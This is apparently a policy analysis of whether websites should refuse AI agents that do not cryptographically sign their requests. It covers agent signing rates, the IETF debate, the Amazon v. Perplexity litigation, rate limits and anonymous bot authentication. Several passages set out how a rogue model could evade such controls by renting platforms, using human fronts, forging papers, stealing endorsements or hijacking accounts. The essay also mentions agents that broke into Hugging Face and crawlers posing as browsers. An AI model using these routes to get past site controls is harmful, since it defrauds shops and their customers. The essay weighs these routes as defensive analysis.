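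Removals as slow as the phone system's would be a bigger problem with a rogue model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spread through its systems in under 13 hours, so a deadline of two days, let alone ten working days, would have come too late. But a website that distrusts a platform can refuse its traffic immediately, without waiting for a regulator or governing body, if it is willing to lose the platform's honest customers.

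Robocallers adapted over months and years by renting real numbers, opening new carriers and perhaps switching to texts. A capable model could try a similar range of alternatives in an afternoon, as the agents in July did when Hugging Face refused their first requests. It would have more trouble with steps that need a legal person. Under the FCC's proposal, carriers would collect government identification from the owners of the companies that send them calls, and proof of a real business address. A model can't supply these honestly, so it would need forged papers or a human front.

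## Which legitimate agents a ban shuts out, and what softer rules admit

Checks on government identification and business addresses would also turn away people who run harmless agents without a company. In the cost model, their visits count towards e, the share of legitimate unattested visits whose operators cannot become attested. The model's value of 40% for e was a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the real share, but there is better evidence on who these operators are and why they don't sign.

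### How many agents sign

Searches found no published figure for how much agent traffic is signed, so counts of products have to stand in for it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 agent products, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Twenty-one products had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six used Chrome-like names and home or local network addresses, so their visits resembled a person's. Google, Amazon and Meta have since begun to sign some traffic, so a count today would be higher.

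Some requests from Google's agents are unattested for innocent reasons. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the standard is still a draft and that websites have relied for decades on network addresses and the names bots give themselves. Some of Google's agents do not sign at all, and those that do sign only some of their requests. Google therefore advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. A shop that insisted on signatures would refuse genuine Google requests that it could have confirmed by their address.

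A few companies could quickly change the signed share of traffic. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (Edwards, 2026), written for HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, attributes 69.1% of the AI traffic the company observed in 2025 to OpenAI, 16.3% to Meta, 10.8% to Anthropic, 2.4% to Perplexity and 1.4% to Google. These shares total 100%, so the breakdown apparently leaves out agents that HUMAN could not identify. If all five companies signed every request, the signed share would look nearly complete, but nothing would change for someone running an agent at home. A high signing rate, if anyone publishes one, will therefore be weak evidence that a ban excludes few people.

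Some companies do not even give their crawlers a recognisable name. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites about invented people and businesses and showed every visiting crawler a different version. One crawler might receive a page saying that Alice came from New York, and another a page saying Los Angeles. After two months they asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered that Alice came from Los Angeles, its information had evidently come from the crawler that received that version.

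The method gave results for 18 chatbots. Nine returned text served to a crawler that their maker openly declares. Six, including xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen, returned text served to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi seemed to rotate through many such names. Seiden and colleagues studied names, which anyone can fake, not signatures. Fetching a page for a chatbot is also simpler than placing an order. Still, a request that poses as an ordinary browser is very unlikely to carry its operator's signature, so unattested agents probably include some run by well-funded companies that could sign if they wanted to.

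### Who would stay outside

Large firms would lose access only until they finished introducing signatures, but a person who runs an open-source agent on a home computer could be shut out for good. Generating a key is easy, but getting onto an accepted list is harder. Nemethi (2025), in the August opinion piece *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, complained that Cloudflare's list required an application, compliance with its policy and a minimum amount of traffic, and that Cloudflare delisted bots whose traffic dropped off. The requirements may have changed since. But a traffic minimum is an obvious way to keep a list manageable, and an agent that serves one family will never reach it.

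That family could rent a browser from an accepted platform, which would sign for it. This costs money and passes the family's logins through another company. It also gives a rogue model on the same platform more customers to hide among.

In an essay republished by Techdirt as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes others who depend on automated access. Journalists and watchdogs use it to investigate discrimination, researchers to find security flaws, the Internet Archive to preserve old pages, and shoppers to compare prices. The essay also mentions accessibility tools for people with disabilities. Some of these users could get a key and a place on a list without much trouble, but a journalist or watchdog may need approval from the site they are investigating.

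### Why a site might refuse them anyway

The EFF concedes that AI bots can slow a site down or take it offline, and that some sites cannot afford to upgrade. More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted in March that this would not happen until the end of 2027 (Fortune, 2026).

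*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026), a draft written to inform the IETF working group, explains why the usual defences are unsatisfactory. A site can save copies of popular pages to avoid generating them again, but this doesn't work for every page, and some take a lot of computing to generate. Sites therefore block network addresses, which also blocks anyone else using those addresses. People blocked by mistake aren't told what went wrong or how to fix it.

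Even so, Nottingham points out that a site can deal with heavy traffic by acting on the behaviour alone, without knowing who sent the requests. The ban is also poorly suited to this problem. By Cloudflare's count, 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for training AI models, up from 22% in spring 2025, and much of that crawling presumably comes from large companies that could sign their requests and keep crawling.

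Fraud is a better reason for a ban. Edwards reports that HUMAN flagged an average of 402,000 attempts per organisation to abuse accounts after login, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Criminals have also used an AI browser agent to work through stolen card details. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, which appears to summarise the same research, adds that account takeover attempts fell by more than 30% overall while attacks after login rose. Attacks through accounts that an agent had created rose by 89%. So attackers were already moving into the channels that sites trust, where a ban on unattested agents offers little protection, though the figures do not show why they moved.

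HUMAN's most quoted finding is that the rates of benign and malicious automation differed by only half a percentage point across everything it analysed, a sample that PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical* puts at more than one quadrillion interactions in 2025. The finding compares how common the two kinds of automation are, not how similarly they behave. Edwards gives neither rate, and half a point is a small gap between 20% and 20.5% but a large one between 0.5% and 1%.

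HUMAN also has a commercial interest here, because it sells a product that sorts trustworthy agents from dangerous ones. In the research that *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* describes, a scraper that spoofed its identity counted as malicious, so a harmless bot that called itself Chrome could have been misclassified. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not separate attested from unattested automation. It suggests that refusing all automation would turn away many harmless visitors, but it does not show how many of them a ban on unattested agents would affect.

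Signatures most directly address impersonation. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agent Traffic Surging While Most Organizations Lack Visibility* (2026) reports that DataDome, another company that sells bot protection, counted millions of fraudulent requests made in the names of well-known agents, especially Meta's crawler and ChatGPT. Impersonation also harms honest operators, because a site may block the name that an impostor has used.

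Finally, a site may not want agents at all. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps and argues that they should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. A shop can object to how agents affect its sales without showing that they are dangerous. For example, some agents bypass the personalised recommendations on Amazon's pages, which is a commercial concern that has little to do with rogue models.

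### Objections from the EFF and at the IETF

The EFF supports protecting sites from overly aggressive bots, but it objects to technology that lets a site recognise each bot, because a site that can use it to refuse attackers can just as easily refuse competitors, dissidents and people who haven't paid. If sites admitted only bots on a preapproved list, they could charge for a place on it, and researchers, archivists and start-ups might not be able to pay.

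This argument is strong for public pages. An archive or a study of discrimination is valuable partly because it covers sites whose owners would rather be left out. The argument is much weaker for payments and changes of address, which an archivist doesn't need to make.

Several engineers raised related worries when the working group met in Montréal on 4 November 2025, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Daniel Gillmor imagined a bot from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that wants to see the price an anonymous person would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price. Samuel Schlesinger said that enabling a site to block such a bot would be a bad outcome. The worry is plausible because, according to Nottingham's draft, some sites already try to keep prices from bots, although the evidence is anecdotal.

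Under a ban, this tester could sign and perhaps record a false price, or it could pose as an ordinary customer. If many honest testers posed as customers, disguise would become a less reliable sign of bad intent, and sites would find it harder to pick out rogue agents.

At the same meeting, Alissa Cooper asked whether sites care about a bot's identity or only about its behaviour. She considered identity a poor proxy for behaviour, and the experiments and the phone record largely support her. Identity checks did almost nothing in Nguyen and Husain's simulation once an attacker held valid credentials, and plenty of illegal calls carried the top grade. But identity has some value as a proxy because a site can attach a history to it, and a signer that has behaved well for a year is probably safer to admit than an unknown one.

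Nottingham warned the meeting that reputations build up over time and could concentrate the market in a few established bots. A new agent starts with no reputation and can't earn one if sites refuse agents without one. Gillmor argued that if sites and disguised bots keep trying to outwit each other with or without the standard, its overall effect would be to give well-resourced providers a fast lane.

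Signatures can also help small operators. A bot that runs on rented servers loses its reputation whenever its network address changes. A signature would let it keep that reputation, according to Nottingham's draft. Meunier, who co-wrote the standard, said at the meeting that fair access for bots was part of the aim. These benefits come from allowing agents to sign, whereas most of the harm to small operators comes from refusing agents that don't.

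The minutes record individual remarks, and the group has kept working on the standard since. But its chairs acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with its charter, so the group was far from agreeing on what sites should be able to do with a bot's identity.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the best-known dispute over an agent that doesn't identify itself, is still in court. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the Comet browser's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant a name that would let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts.

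An appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court based its decision on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots in the user's own browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity never contacts Amazon's servers, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The court also found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. It limited its ruling to the anti-hacking laws and left open whether the result would be the same for a more autonomous agent, or one whose maker contacts the site directly.

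The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, joined by Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations. But the ruling does not give agents a right to enter. In his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points to a footnote that leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

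On 10 September the appeals court declined Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to Constantin. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), dated 1 December, reports that a judge trimmed the amended suit but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The case has not settled whether a shop can keep out an agent sent by its own customer.

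For now, the August ruling gives companies a reason to run their agents inside the user's own browser, where sites have the most trouble telling the agent from the customer. Cooley warns that the legal risk is greater for agents that don't relay their traffic through the user's computer. These include the cloud-based agents that can most easily sign their requests.

An agent company also has no incentive to sign its requests if it expects a site to refuse them either way, since signing only makes it easier to block. One of Amazon's complaints in its dispute with Meta was that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and Meta has since begun to sign a small number of its requests. But Amazon had also asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse altogether.

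### Rules between admission and refusal

A site can choose from several rules softer than a ban. Like a ban, they all leave the four laundering routes open, because they don't change what happens when someone presents a valid key or login. They differ in which banned agents they readmit and in how much a rogue model can do without using someone else's identity.

| Rule | Who gets back in | Who stays out | What a rogue model needs a borrowed identity for |
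|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unattested agents | Nobody | All unattested agents | Everything |
| Rate limits for unsigned agents | Home agents, journalists, small price checkers, accessibility tools | Archives and large studies, in practice | High-volume activity |
| Refusing only impostors | Everyone who doesn't use another operator's name | Nobody honest, once the named operators sign everything | Posing as a known operator |
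| Attestation only for payments and account changes | Everyone who only reads public pages | Unattested agents that buy things | Payments and account changes |
| Anonymous vetting | Vetted operators who don't want sites to know who they are | Operators that no vetting organisation accepts | Everything, unless it can register itself cheaply |

Rate limits address the complaint about server load. Suppose a shop allows each unsigned agent 60 pages an hour. A price checker that follows 50 products stays within the limit. An archive would need about ten weeks to copy 100,000 pages, so it would have to sign its requests or ask for an exception. But the shop has to count requests by some identifier, usually the network address. An attacker with 1,000 addresses can therefore fetch 60,000 pages an hour, while students who share one university address also share one limit. Rate limits also add almost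 nothing to the site's existing defences against a rogue model trying to place a single fraudulent order.

A site can refuse only impostors. It then rejects a request that claims to come from, say, Google's agent but lacks Google's signature, and treats unnamed visitors as before. This hardly burdens honest agents and makes a well-known name much harder to fake. The rule works only for operators that sign every request, which Google does not yet do. Until it does, the site has to check network addresses instead. A rogue model can avoid the rule by claiming no name, but it then loses any privileges the name would have brought.

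### Open pages, guarded payments

A shop could instead let anyone read its public pages and ask for attestation only when an agent tries to pay or change an account. Stopping agents from reading is hard anyway. Seiden and colleagues got results from 18 chatbots. Ten returned text that search engines' crawlers had collected, and twelve kept returning content from the test sites after the researchers took some sites offline and told all crawlers to stay away from the others. So if a site lets search engines crawl it in order to appear in their results, agents it has refused can still read much of its content second-hand.

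The cost model gives a rough idea of when this rule beats the ban. In the example with well-watched channels, the ban gained $1.8 million and cost excluded visitors $800,000. If a tenth of the harm from rogue agents comes from reading public pages, the shop gives up $180,000 of the gain by opening those pages. It comes out ahead if the readers it readmits account for more than 22.5% of the exclusion cost.

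That seems likely for most shops. Edwards reports that 2.3% of agents' activity is on checkout pages. The share of visits that include a purchase must be somewhat higher, because a visit usually covers several pages. If one visit in ten includes a purchase, the softer rule is still better unless blocking a purchase does about 31 times as much harm as blocking a visit to read. The result would differ for a site where the pages themselves are what is valuable, such as a newspaper archive.

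The rule also fits the technology fairly well. Google's guide suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer a request immediately, check the signature afterwards and penalise the sender's later requests if the signature is invalid. This is reasonable for page requests but much too late for payments.

A rogue model would still be able to reach the checkout through a hijacked account, a rented platform or a human helper. The growth in attacks after login suggests that shops most need other protection at the checkout, such as asking the account owner to approve the payment on another device. A shop that does this could perhaps also let an unattested agent finish the purchase once the owner has approved it. That would readmit the home shopping agent and the accessibility tool whose user cannot use the checkout page unaided. It would not stop a rogue model whose human helper owns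 the account, because the helper would approve the payment.

### Anonymous Bot Authentication, step by step

Rate limits work better if a site can count agents without relying on network addresses. Rescorla and Barnes published their draft of Anonymous Bot Authentication in July 2026 to make this possible without telling the site whose agent is visiting. Rescorla had argued at the Montréal meeting that the group should protect sites from heavy traffic and not help them discriminate between bots. The system works as follows:

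1. An operator registers with an anchor, an organisation that vets operators against a published policy. The anchor may require a registered company, a domain name or a fee, and the draft gives $100 as an example.
2. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement, which is meant to work at any number of sites.
3. On its first visit to a site, the agent sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The proof contains a code tied to the site's domain name and the current time period. The code comes out the same if the agent tries again in that period, so the site can spot a repeat.
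4. The site, or a service working with it, gives the agent a credential with a usage limit, such as 1,000 requests. All agents from the same anchor get the same limit.
5. The agent presents the credential with its later requests. The site can tell that each request is within some agent's limit, but the credential doesn't let it link the requests to one another or to an operator. Once the agent reaches the limit, the site can refuse it.

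The proof in step 3 takes far more computing power than using the credential, so the agent uses the proof to get a credential rather than for every request.

A site that adopted this system could no longer refuse a particular competitor or critic if it accepted the anchor that had vetted them. The anchor can refuse an operator, but normally can't do so for one site only. This answers much of the EFF's objection. It may not help the Consumer Reports bot, because a site could still show one price to everyone with a bot's credential and another to people. The bot would be sure to see the same prices as people only if the same anchors also vouched for human visitors and the site couldn't tell bots and people apart.

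The drawback is that a site can't single out one abusive agent. Suppose an anchor has vetted 200 agents, each with a limit of 1,000 requests a day, and one is testing stolen passwords. The site can tolerate the abuse, lower the limit for all 200, or stop accepting the anchor. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that patterns of misuse such as password testing become harder to detect, although the site can still look at network addresses and other clues.

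How well the usage limit works also depends on how hard it is to register. An attacker who wants 50,000 requests a day needs 50 registrations. These would cost $5,000 at $100 each, which would deter many people, but only $50 at $1 each, in which case the limit would hardly matter. A rogue model that wants to place one fraudulent order needs only one registration at either price. Strict vetting would make that registration harder to get, but it would also shut out more of the home users and small researchers whom the system could otherwise readmit. Agents that visit different sites can also get round the limits by sharing the allowances they don't need.

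A model could enter the system by three of the four laundering routes. It could rent a platform that already has an endorsement, pay a person to register, or steal an endorsement, and the site's operator would then know less about it than under Web Bot Auth. The fourth route, hijacking a customer account, is unaffected because the system vouches for bots and doesn't check who owns an account. In the cost model, anonymity lowers e but probably also lowers d. Anonymity therefore seems better suited to reading public pages, where most of the harm comes from volume, than to payments, where a shop needs to know whom to refuse next time.

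Somebody also has to run the anchors. Rescorla and Barnes want agents to need only a few credentials, which is easiest with few anchors. A company that hosts many sites could run its own anchor, but a small site could not, because bot operators would not bother to register with it. Cloudflare is an obvious candidate, so it might keep the power that Nemethi complained about, though an anchor would have less control over which sites an accepted agent could visit. The design is also some way from ready. Rescorla and Barnes call it a work in progress that has not had significant security analysis, and they note that the underlying protocol may not yet let an agent reuse its endorsement at more than one site.
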